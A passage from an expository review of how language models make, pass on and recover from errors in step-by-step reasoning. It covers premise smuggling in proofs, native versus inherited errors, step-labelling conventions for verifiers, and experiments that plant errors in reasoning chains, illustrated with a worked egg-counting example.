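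Rewarding the models for asking, answering conditionally or abstaining raised the scores to between 51.73 and 57.20. That is a large improvement, but a model that always abstained would score 50.

Models still often filled gaps with assumptions in late 2026. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) tested five models on questions that refer to something the researchers had removed. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, with little difference between models. In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question. It was right only on the complete version in 97 of those cases, and only on the incomplete version in 20.

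A model that silently fills a gap in its information can still reach the right answer. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered 60% to 70% of the cases in a medical benchmark from the incomplete initial information alone. They therefore measured whether a model had asked for enough information separately from whether its answer was correct.

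The researchers let models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, request missing facts one at a time. The models recognised that they needed more information but often stopped asking too early. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They solved the same problems when given the missing facts, so they failed because they asked for too little, not because they reasoned badly. Recent models reliably asked for the missing numbers in simple school mathematics, so those problems were no longer a useful test.

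That success depends on a setting designed for asking clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that in ordinary use, models can recognise an ambiguous question when told to classify it, but rarely ask the user what it means. They ask even less often when the prompt includes retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

### Unjustified assumptions in written proofs

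A mathematical proof is faulty if it relies on an unproved claim that is neither given nor an established result, even if the claim is true. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs by 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42. The graders assigned the first error in each failed proof to one of four classes: logic, assumption, creativity (a hopeless approach), and algebra or arithmetic.

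Logic errors were the most common type, but they include "unjustified leaps", and assumption errors cover unproven claims that undermine later steps. The two classes overlap when a model skips a crucial step by calling it trivial, as o3-mini often did. So the count of assumption errors probably understates how often the proofs relied on something unproved.

Two other lists of errors also divide assumptions among several classes. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) has separate classes for ideas proposed without any argument, fabricated statements, and general claims that rest on a few examples. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) lists circular reasoning as an error, in which a proof assumes what it is supposed to establish.

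In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) use the term "premise smuggling" for presenting an unsupported claim as background knowledge. They examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. All eight were wrong or incomplete, and each relied on at least one smuggled premise.

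One question is whether a certain random field and a shifted copy of it agree on which events have probability zero, and the correct answer is that they do not. In one attempt, the model's proof contains the false claim that the field agrees in this sense with a simpler, well-understood one, followed by the sentence "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The rest of the proof follows correctly from that claim. In another attempt, the model used an algebraic identity that fails in this setting and did not mark it as an assumption.

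Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried to detect smuggled premises automatically. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a language model judged each sentence the program found. All five sentences that the model confirmed did contain smuggled premises, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the error was mostly a real result applied where its conditions do not hold.

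The result of eight out of eight doesn't show how common the fault is. The researchers chose these questions partly because mathematicians' reports on stronger models had pointed to unjustified premises or invented citations. They also judged the proofs themselves, in three specialised fields. Models have become much better at proofs since the 2025 olympiad, but none of these analyses covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the rate of unjustified assumptions in those models' written proofs is unknown.

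Formal proofs leave less room for this fault, because a program accepts a step only if it follows by a stated rule from what the proof already contains. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a language in which the word "assume" opens a block for each assumption. One of its six error types is the "malformed assumption", where the model assumes something that is not a valid formula, such as the made-up name "A_and_B". The checker reports only the first error in each proof, so a malformed assumption can hide a logical mistake later in the proof.

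## Derived premises and the errors they inherit

When a model derives a premise through faulty reasoning, later steps that rely on it can be wrong even if their own reasoning is sound. Most of the wrong premises in GridPuzzle were wrong conclusions from earlier steps.

### Twelve times five is fifty

A farmer has 5 boxes of 12 eggs. Eight eggs break, and the farmer sells the rest at $0.50 each. There were 60 eggs, 52 are left, and they bring in 26.00. Suppose a model writes this instead:

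| Step | What the model writes | Correct value | Premises | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 5 = 50 eggs | 60 | The problem | Native |
| 2 | 50 − 8 = 42 eggs left | 52 | The problem; step 1 | Inherited |
| 3 | 42 × 0.50 = 21.00 | 26.00 | The problem; step 2 | Inherited |

The error in step 1 is native, and the errors in steps 2 and 3 are inherited because those steps follow correctly from a wrong result. Researchers also call inherited errors propagated, cascading or accumulation errors.

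Steps 2 and 3 are valid, but they don't help anyone who wants to know what the farmer earned. Nothing supports the claim that there were 50 eggs, so the subtraction gives no reason to believe that 42 are left. Step 2 shows only that if there were 50 eggs, 42 are left. An examiner might still give marks for step 2, under a practice known as "error carried forward", because an exam partly tests whether the pupil can subtract.

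A model can also carry a derived premise over incorrectly from one step to the next. If step 1 had correctly given 60 and step 2 had started from 50, the error would have originated in step 2.

The number of errors in this chain depends on how one counts:

- **By step**, there are three, because all three conclusions are false.
- **By first error**, there is one, at step 1, and the count leaves steps 2 and 3 unjudged.
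- **By root cause**, there is one arithmetic mistake, which affects three steps.

Counting errors by step makes the model look as if it can barely calculate, although it did two of its three calculations correctly. Counting by root cause better shows what needs fixing, since correcting one multiplication and carrying the result through the later steps repairs the whole chain. But counting this way requires knowing which steps depend on which.

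### Checking a step against its own premises

Mukherjee and colleagues built their premise graphs for this purpose. They define the premises of a step *s* as a set *P* of earlier statements with two properties. *F*(*s* | *P*) is 1 if *P* is enough to check whether *s* is correct, and 0 otherwise.

- **Verifiability:** *F*(*s* | *P*) = 1, so the set is enough by itself.
- **Minimality:** *F*(*s* | *P* without *p*) = 0 for every member *p*, so nothing in the set is superfluous.

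The problem statement counts as step 0 and can be a premise. Step 3 of the egg chain uses the price from the problem statement and the number of eggs from step 2, so its premise set contains those two steps but not step 1.

The definition works only if "enough to check" means enough to check the step in a single inference. Otherwise, the problem statement would be enough to check every step, since a reader could calculate everything from it, and no earlier step would ever be a premise. The prompts avoid this problem by limiting premises to statements the next step directly relies on. A step may also have more than one minimal set of premises. If a chain gives the number of eggs twice, either statement will do. But if one gives 60 and the other 50, whether the next step inherits an error depends on which is chosen as the premise.

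The method has three stages:

1. **Find the premises.** A language model reads the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists the statements that the step relies on.
2. **Look for native errors.** The model checks the calculations in the step with no other text in view. It then sees the step with its premises only, under an instruction to assume that they are correct, and decides whether the step follows.
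3. **Trace inherited errors.** A program walks through the graph. If a step passed both checks but has a wrong premise, the program labels it an inherited error.

In the egg chain, step 1 fails the calculation check, and steps 2 and 3 pass both checks. The program then labels step 2 inherited because it rests on step 1. Step 2 now counts as wrong, so the program gives step 3 the same label. The language model only has to check each step on its own terms, because the program identifies the inherited errors. This method loses some information, since a step with bad reasoning from a wrong premise gets only the native label, whereas GridPuzzle records both faults as 4a.

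For the first stage, Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about every pair of steps separately. On correct grade-school solutions, GPT-4o then found 99% of the genuine premises, up from 94%, but only 75% of the premises it listed were genuine, down from 89%. It often listed the premises of a step's premises too. Asking about all earlier steps at once worked better overall, and the three strongest models at this task found between 89% and 98% of the premises that way.

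The researchers care more about missing premises than superfluous ones, because a step can't be checked without all its premises. That priority is right for the second stage, but in the third, a superfluous premise that is wrong will cause the program to mark a sound step as an inherited error.

### Half of the inherited errors

To test the method, the researchers made a dataset called PERL. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solve problems from four collections, including GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and took 203 solutions with right answers and 214 with wrong ones. They added another 190 by having GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions and rewrite the later steps to follow from those errors.

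OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 items by hand and found fault with 4 premise labels and 5 error labels. By o1-preview's labels, the chains contain 2,134 correct steps, 764 native errors and 741 inherited errors, so nearly half of the wrong steps were wrong only because of an earlier error.

The researchers then compared two ways of judging a step. In one, the model saw the question and the whole chain up to that step, and chose a label. In the other, it went through the three stages with the premises that it had picked itself. The table gives the share of steps labelled correctly in the wrong solutions to grade-school problems:

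| Model | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole chain | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | Whole chain | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Both models found about half of the inherited errors when given the premises, compared with just over one in ten when given the whole chain. The second stage limits how many the method can find, because if the model overlooks a native error, the program can't trace the errors inherited from it.

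But false alarms also increased. Llama wrongly flagged about 11% of the correct steps in these solutions, up from 3%, and GPT-4o about 6%, up from 4%. The increase was larger on harder problems. In entirely correct solutions to competition problems, Llama's false alarms rose from about 4% of steps to 22%, and GPT-4o's from 1% to 8%. A checker that flags more than a fifth of the steps in a correct solution would be hard to use.

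When the researchers replaced the models' own premises with those of o1-preview, the models found slightly fewer inherited errors (56% for Llama and 42% for GPT-4o) but accepted more of the correct steps. Superfluous premises probably explain both changes, because the inherited-error label can spread through each one to sound steps as well as unsound ones.

The instructions may explain some of the gap between the two conditions. The whole-chain prompt defined inherited errors and included them as a label, but it also instructed the model to focus only on whether the current step was valid, and to mark it as correct unless it found a specific error. A step with an inherited error is valid, so a model that followed these instructions literally would mark it as correct.

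Other evidence suggests that the difficulty doesn't come only from that wording. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had models judge every step of olympiad solutions, with a prompt stating that any step based on an earlier error is incorrect. GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% and GPT-4.1 only 14%. The two weaker models therefore missed most of the wrong steps despite the explicit instruction, though these figures mix native and inherited errors, and the mathematics is much harder than egg-selling.

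*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of this failure. Its artificial puzzles use rules such as "SG → C6", meaning that whoever has SG may derive C6. In one chain, the model invents a rule to get SG, then applies the real rule to get C6. GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole chain, rejected the invented rule but gave full marks to the next step, which depended on it. A method that accepts only sound earlier steps as premises kept its macro-F1 score, which weighs sound and unsound steps equally, at 89% or more in chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

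You et al. built those puzzles so that later steps clearly inherit errors from earlier ones. On a benchmark of long chains from real models, the same method scored 0.708, compared with 0.699 for a simpler method that trusts all earlier steps. They explain that inherited errors are limited in such data and that annotators do not always mark them. The benefit of tracking premises therefore depends on the number of inherited errors and on whether anyone has labelled them.

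Mukherjee and colleagues also found that every model handled planted errors better than natural ones in every collection. When given premises, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with planted errors, but 65% in those with natural errors. They conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how well models perform. That is probably true, but these averages include correct steps, which the models nearly always recognise. If the planted errors came later in the chain than the natural ones, that alone would raise the scores. The planted errors are also in solutions to problems that the small model could solve.

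### Labels for the steps after a mistake

Anyone who labels a dataset step by step has to decide how to label steps 2 and 3 of the egg chain. To compare the options, suppose the chain has two more steps. In step 4, the model writes that the broken eggs would have sold for 8 × 0.50 = 4.00, which is true and depends only on the problem. In step 5, it calculates what the farmer would have earned without the breakage as 21.00 + 4.00 = 24.00. This step has a wrong premise, 21.00, and a new addition error.

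| Step | Native or inherited | First error only | Every later step wrong | Dependent steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 12 × 5 = 50 | Native | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2: 50 − 8 = 42 | Inherited | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3: 42 × 0.50 = 21.00 | Inherited | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4: 8 × 0.50 = 4.00 | Correct | No label | Wrong | Correct |
| 5: 21.00 + 4.00 = 24.00 | Native | No label | Wrong | Wrong |

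The practice of labelling a solution only up to its first error goes back at least to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team had people label 800,000 steps to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only its answer. They stopped at the first wrong step for two practical reasons. First, they wanted to compare this training with training on whole solutions marked right or wrong. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but step labels also show where it is, and labelling later steps would have given the step-by-step method an even larger advantage in information. Second, stopping there limited the labelling work, since a person who has to decide whether a solution is correct is in effect looking for its first mistake.

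Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, kept the convention but gave a different reason. If one step finds *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, later steps may apply the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong value, and whether those steps are correct is debatable. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and discards everything after the first wrong step. In its example, a model drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression, then simplifies the altered expression without further mistakes. The paper describes the ultimate correctness of those later steps as undefined. That seems too strong, because the steps are valid but rest on a false premise, and the label "inherited" expresses both facts.

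First-error labels show where the reasoning first went wrong, but not how far that error spread or whether the model later made new mistakes, like the addition in step 5.

Even the location of an error can be disputed. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a checker with labels from Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs. Its labels mark the first step that is not justified, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. As training went on, the number of times the checker flagged a step before the one ProcessBench marks rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The paper attributes most of the checker's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference, but has not tested the explanation directly. Readers can also place the error too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a plausible passage may look suspicious only once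 its consequences appear. Someone skimming the egg chain might notice nothing wrong until the total looks too low.

Some rules for labeling the steps after an error are more careful than others. *AutoPRM* (2024) treats every step after the first significant error as incorrect, even those that don't depend on the error, like step 4. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) does the same, though it acknowledges that a later step need not depend on every earlier one. Among later steps, Pandit and colleagues mark only those that derive from a mistake as incorrect. Their instructions to annotators give the example of 1 + 1 = 3 followed by adding 5 to get 8, where the addition is right but the step is still incorrect. They chose this rule because a solution in a mathematics competition has to be right throughout to earn full marks.

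The careful version shows how much of a solution one can rely on, but not how many mistakes the model made. Pandit and colleagues' annotators labelled 1,860 steps and marked 780 (42%) as incorrect. The labels alone don't show whether these come from many independent mistakes or from a few early ones that affected many later steps. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, instead labels the places where a violation occurs, and unchanged steps after an error are not automatically counted as wrong.

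**Labelling by root cause** keeps the later steps and records what made them wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,872 chains in which models answer questions about recordings. Two large models labelled each step, and people reviewed the labels. A wrong step gets one of six types, such as "existence" (it describes a sound that isn't in the recording), "semantic" (it gets the spoken words wrong) or "reasoning". A later step that is wrong only because it relies on an earlier error gets that error's type. For example, if one step describes a dog barking when there is no bark, and a later step picks an answer because of the bark, both are labelled existence errors.

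Suppose someone reads the egg problem aloud and the model mistakes "twelve" for "ten". It writes 10 × 5 = 50, and steps 2 and 3 are the same as before, as are their native and inherited labels. But by root cause, those two steps are now semantic errors, not the reasoning errors they were after the bad multiplication. The root-cause label shows that better arithmetic would not have helped.

But a root-cause label does not show whether a mistake is new. A chain with one imagined bark and two steps that rely on it has three existence errors, the same as a chain with three different imagined sounds. Zhao and colleagues found that existence errors account for 32% of the 9,693 wrong steps and reasoning errors for 9%, and concluded that many failures begin with perception. Their data also show that perception errors dominate the early steps, where they can affect the most later steps. Because the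 32% includes inherited errors, existence errors could make up a smaller share of separate mistakes. Labelling each step with both its root cause and whether its error is native would settle the question.

The choice of convention also affects a checker's score. Pandit and colleagues tested the same models on finding every wrong step and on finding only the first, scoring each task by the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect items. GPT-5 scored 85.8 on finding every wrong step and 69.7 on finding the first, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 and 52.5. A checker that places the first error one step too late gets no credit for that solution when it has to find the first wrong step, but loses only one step when it has to find them all.

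### Errors that cancel out

Two wrong premises can produce a true conclusion. Suppose the model works out 12 × 5 as 62 instead of 60 and misreads the number of broken eggs as 10 instead of 8. It then writes 62 − 10 = 52, the right number of eggs, and 52 × 0.50 = 26.00, the right answer.

Under GridPuzzle's rules, the subtraction would count as a right conclusion from a wrong premise, and the last multiplication as faultless, because 52 matches the gold solution. Mukherjee and colleagues' program would label both steps inherited errors, since it passes the label along whatever the numbers are. The two methods differ over the number 52, which is true but has no support in the chain. The subtraction inherits two false premises, while the multiplication inherits a premise that is only unsupported. The answer is no more trustworthy than a lucky guess, and the same reasoning would probably fail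 if the farmer had six boxes.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* defines an incorrect step so that any solution containing one has a wrong final answer. Under this definition, even 12 × 5 = 62 counts as a correct step if the solution's final answer is right. The definition may be convenient for estimating a solution's chances of success, but it is not what people usually mean by a correct step.

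Right answers with faulty steps are too common to ignore. In ProcessBench, experts found an error in 3.5% of the grade-school solutions that had the right answer, and in 18.8% and 32.2% of such solutions in two harder collections. A later error may have cancelled the first, or the model may have corrected the mistake or never used the wrong result. The labels don't distinguish these cases because the annotators stopped at the first error.

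### Wrong premises that a step can do without

A sentence may mention a wrong result without relying on it. In "The farmer has 50 eggs at 0.50 each, so two eggs cost 1.00", the count of 50 is wrong, but the conclusion needs only the price. The count is therefore not a premise under the minimality condition, and the step is correct. A checker that treated every statement in the sentence as a premise would wrongly report an inherited error.

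The sentence "There were 50 eggs and only 8 broke, so some are left" is harder to classify. Strictly speaking, it inherits the error because it uses the 50, but any total above 8 would support the same conclusion. One can test whether an inherited error is harmless by substituting the correct value and seeing whether the conclusion changes. With the correct total of 60 eggs, some are still left, so the error is harmless. The last sentence of GPT-4's chain on the diet puzzle also passes this test, since correcting Wesley's and Tom's diets does not change Raymond's.

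Sometimes a step makes a false statement that no later step uses. Mukherjee and colleagues would label this a native error. Under Zhao and colleagues' annotation prompt, the step counts as correct, because a false claim is an error only if it appears in the answer or a later step leading to the answer relies on it. The expert proof annotations in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) fall between these two approaches. They record the first fatal error, which makes the whole proof invalid, separately from recoverable local errors.

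Zhao and colleagues' rule suits their aim of finding the errors that affect the outcome. But it makes a step's label depend on later steps, so nobody can apply it until the chain is finished. It would also undercount hallucinated premises, because it leaves out sounds that a model invents but doesn't use. The same model may well rely on an invented sound in the next recording.

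## How far a wrong intermediate conclusion travels

A wrong intermediate result does not always lead to a wrong answer. In the egg problem, where the right answer is 26.00, suppose the model has just written 12 × 5 = 50. The chain can continue in four ways:

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The error spreads | 50 − 8 = 42; 42 × 0.50 = 21.00 | Wrong |
| The model silently bypasses it | 60 − 8 = 52; 52 × 0.50 = 26.00 | Right |
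| The model openly corrects it | "Wait, 12 × 5 is 60"; then 52 and 26.00 | Right |
| A second error cancels it | 50 − 8 = 52; 52 × 0.50 = 26.00 | Right |

The last three are all recoveries, but a silent bypass and a cancellation can look alike. A model that writes 50 − 8 = 52 may have made a subtraction error that happened to give the right answer (a cancellation), or it may have used the right total, 60, without writing it down (a silent bypass). A cancellation is less likely, because a subtraction error could produce many numbers and only one of them is right.

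A right answer is evidence that the model recovered from an error only if the error would otherwise have changed the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) checked by hand whether the errors it planted would have done so. It calls a recovery "faithful" if the model identifies the error in writing and "unfaithful" if it doesn't.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to count these outcomes in *Faith and Fate*. They took models' solutions to multiplications, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and compared the intermediate values with the correct ones. Their "local" and "propagation" errors correspond roughly to native and inherited errors. A "restoration" error is a correct value reached by a wrong calculation, such as 50 − 8 = 52 when the correct value for that step is 52. These three categories don't cover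 a wrong value that the model miscalculates from wrong inputs.

Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Restoration was common in the puzzles and the list problem. When models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of their correct answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorised many answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a later search that found silent restorations only on questions the model had probably seen in training.

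### Do errors compound?

A common argument is that long chains are bound to fail. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *e* and that one wrong step ruins the answer. A chain of *n* steps then succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.05, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about 60% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds less than 1% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same formula can support a more hopeful conclusion. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate per step. A model with a 5% error rate reaches about 14 steps before its chance of success drops below one half. At 1% it reaches 69 steps, and at 0.1% it reaches 693. So a small improvement in an already accurate model can greatly lengthen the tasks it completes. The paper compares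 the formula's assumptions to those in a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and uses the formula only as an illustration.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that an error at one step doesn't affect the risk at others, and that the model never recovers. All three assumptions are false for language models.

Steps are not all equally risky. In a grid puzzle, repeating a clue is much safer than eliminating options. The difference is even larger if *n* counts tokens instead of steps, because most tokens are easy to predict. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that reliability depends on a handful of decision points. If the number of decision points stops growing as a text gets longer, the extra length adds no risk. That seems right for a long explanation of a short calculation, but in a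 long calculation every line may be a decision point, so the risk may keep growing with length.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) gives a different account of errors in long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic. It proposes that small inaccuracies in the model's attention mechanism accumulate and produce a wrong token only when they cross a threshold. Its formula for accuracy has two parameters, roughly the rate of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. The formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 well on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. If this account is right, inaccuracies can build up towards an error while every step the model has written is still correct.

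### What recovery does to the formula

To allow for recovery, suppose that a model in error gets back on track at each step with probability *r*. Let *x*ₖ be the probability that it is in error after step *k*. It will be in error after the next step if it was right and slips, or if it was wrong and fails to recover:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *e*(1 − *x*ₖ) + (1 − *r*)*x*ₖ = *e* + (1 − *e* − *r*)*x*ₖ

If the model starts out right, so that *x*₀ = 0, the solution is:

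*x*ₙ = *e*/(*e* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ]

With *e* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.2, the first factor is 0.2 and the second is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 0.944. The probability of being in error after ten steps is therefore about 19% instead of 40%, and it never exceeds 20%, however long the chain gets. Setting *r* to zero gives the original formula.

Dziri and colleagues derived essentially the same result in 2023, with a long-run success rate of at most *r*/(*e* + *r*), but drew a pessimistic conclusion. They assumed that *r* is much smaller than *e*, because a model that applies the right operation to a wrong number will reach the right result only by chance. If *r* is 0.001, the long-run probability of error is 98%.

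So the disagreement is mostly about the size of *r*. The pessimistic assumption is reasonable for a model that only works forwards. A model that rereads the problem and redoes its calculations can find errors by checking rather than by luck, so its *r* can be much higher. The recovery model is still crude, since it gives every error the same chance of correction at every step. A miscopied number that the language model never looks at again may have no chance of being corrected.

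### Faults in the civil procedure chains

The figures that Mishra and colleagues published for their law questions allow a rough test of whether faults in different steps are independent. GPT-4o's chains averaged 5.56 steps before the answer, and on average 78.4% of the steps in a chain had no fault. If faults were independent, about 26% of the chains (0.784^5.56) would have no faulty step, but at least 44.5% had none. The 44.5% is a minimum because it counts only fault-free chains that reached the right answer.

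The same calculation gives a gap for all five models:

| Model | Steps before the answer | Fault-free chains if faults were independent | Fault-free chains observed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.56 | 26% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.63 | 24% | 41.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.70 | 16% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.66 | 8% | 13.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.10 | 9% | 13.1% |

So the faults cluster in some chains, and more chains than expected have none. Differences in length explain part of the gap, because short chains are more likely to be flawless. But if half of GPT-4o's chains had 3 steps and half had 8, the predicted share of flawless chains would rise only to 31%.

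The students' own labels show clear clustering in only one of the four models whose chains they read. At least 50% of GPT-4-turbo's chains were fault-free, compared with a predicted 26%. For the other three models, the minimum share of fault-free chains was within about three percentage points of the prediction. Because there were 30 chains per model and the labels give only a minimum, these results neither confirm nor rule out clustering in the weaker models.

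Errors could cluster through inheritance, since a misread rule can spoil every later step that applies it, or because some questions are harder than others. Suppose GPT-4o got 97% of steps right on half the questions and 60% on the other half. The average would be 78.5%, and about 45% of the chains would be flawless, very close to the observed figure, even if no error ever caused another. To separate the two explanations, one could have a model answer each question many times and check whether errors still cluster among its answers to the same question.

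If some faults are inherited from earlier steps, *e* should be the rate at which a step fails when every step before it is correct, because the chance of a flawless chain depends on that rate. The overall fault rate also includes inherited faults, so using it for *e* underestimates the chance that a long chain is flawless.

### Planting an error in a correct chain

Observed chains rarely show which steps caused which, so researchers plant errors. The most detailed study of this kind is Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). They started from questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. For example, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" became "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12".

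The questions came from three collections: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (varied, difficult reasoning tasks). Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation in the GSM8K chains. In the others, they inserted one of five kinds of false statement, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer or a reason for ruling out the right one. The changed step came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain. For the main model, Gemma-2-9B, this produced 21,238 continuations of 7,691 correct chains.

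The table shows how often the model followed the planted error to a wrong answer. The figures in brackets are the model's ordinary accuracy on the collection.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

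For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often where the model was less accurate. This is probably because a model has only its written reasoning to rely on for a hard question, but can answer an easy one without it, even if a sentence in that reasoning is wrong.

How the models recovered is much less certain. A language model, Claude Haiku, sorted the recoveries into silent bypasses and open corrections, and the share of silent bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. Two human annotators, who agreed with each other on 97.4% of a sample, thought that the version used for the main results counted too many open corrections. Neither category fits errors that cancel out, which Jia and Mu count as silent bypasses. These problems don't affect the figures in the table, which depend only on whether answers were right or wrong.

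### Difficulty or type of error?

The comparison between collections has an obvious weakness, because GSM8K was the only one with planted wrong numbers. Perhaps models shrug off a wrong number more easily than a false statement. Jia and Mu therefore added the missing combinations for Gemma, using BBH's multistep arithmetic as the hard counterpart to GSM8K:

| Planted error | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
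|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error spread more on the harder task. In Jia and Mu's regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

Those percentages understate how much the type of error matters. On multistep arithmetic, wrong numbers spread more than three times as often as false statements. The regression attributes much of this difference to difficulty, because multistep arithmetic is the only task at the top level of its difficulty scale and most of the errors planted there were wrong numbers. On BBH's logic and counting tasks, wrong numbers spread slightly less often than false statements. Jia and Mu reasonably suggest that a wrong number does the most damage when the rest of the task is a calculation that uses it.

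Better evidence that difficulty matters comes from MMLU, where the format and the kinds of planted statement were the same across subjects. Across 29 subjects, the share of errors that spread ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% in "global facts". The size of the planted mistake hardly mattered, as adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it and adding 3.

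Errors also spread more often when they were planted earlier. Those planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning spread in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for those planted three quarters of the way through. An early error usually has more steps left to affect, but Jia and Mu found that this did not explain the whole difference.

### The reasoning-trained model

Errors spread much less often in the chains of the DeepSeek model, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It was less accurate than Gemma on all three collections, so if difficulty alone determined how often errors spread, they would have spread more often in its chains than in Gemma's. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to a habit of self-checking that comes from reasoning training.

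That is plausible, but Jia and Mu's setup complicates the comparison. They planted their errors in the solution that the model writes out after its thinking. If the thinking was still in the model's context, the model could copy the right result from it. They also kept only solutions with at least four steps, which left 1,603 continuations and an unusual mix of questions.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, where they altered the models' reasoning itself. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They made seven kinds of change at five points in each chain of thought, then sampled eight continuations. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia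 and a harmless paraphrase of the reasoning so far. In most cases, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of the eight continuations.

The models often recovered after expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing kept the content but removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. Recovering from some disruptions more than tripled the length of the chain.

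These results probably make the models look somewhat more robust than they are. Every model could already solve the problems used, and Jia and Mu would expect errors to do the least harm on such problems. Some of the planted errors may also have been correct steps. In one problem, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a new number that is 12 less than nine times the original. In the example of a wrong step, the new number is both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original. That is correct and leads to the answer, 64.

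### How far the results carry over

All three of Jia and Mu's models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, but an older experiment suggests that the link with difficulty isn't confined to small models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. Another model rewrote one sentence of its reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. Their score, roughly the average share of cases in which the mistake changed the answer, was 0.52 on algebra problems, where the model's accuracy was 43%, and 0.07 on easy science questions, where accuracy was 96%. Scores on the other six collections of questions fell in between, and mistakes generally changed fewer answers where the model was more accurate.

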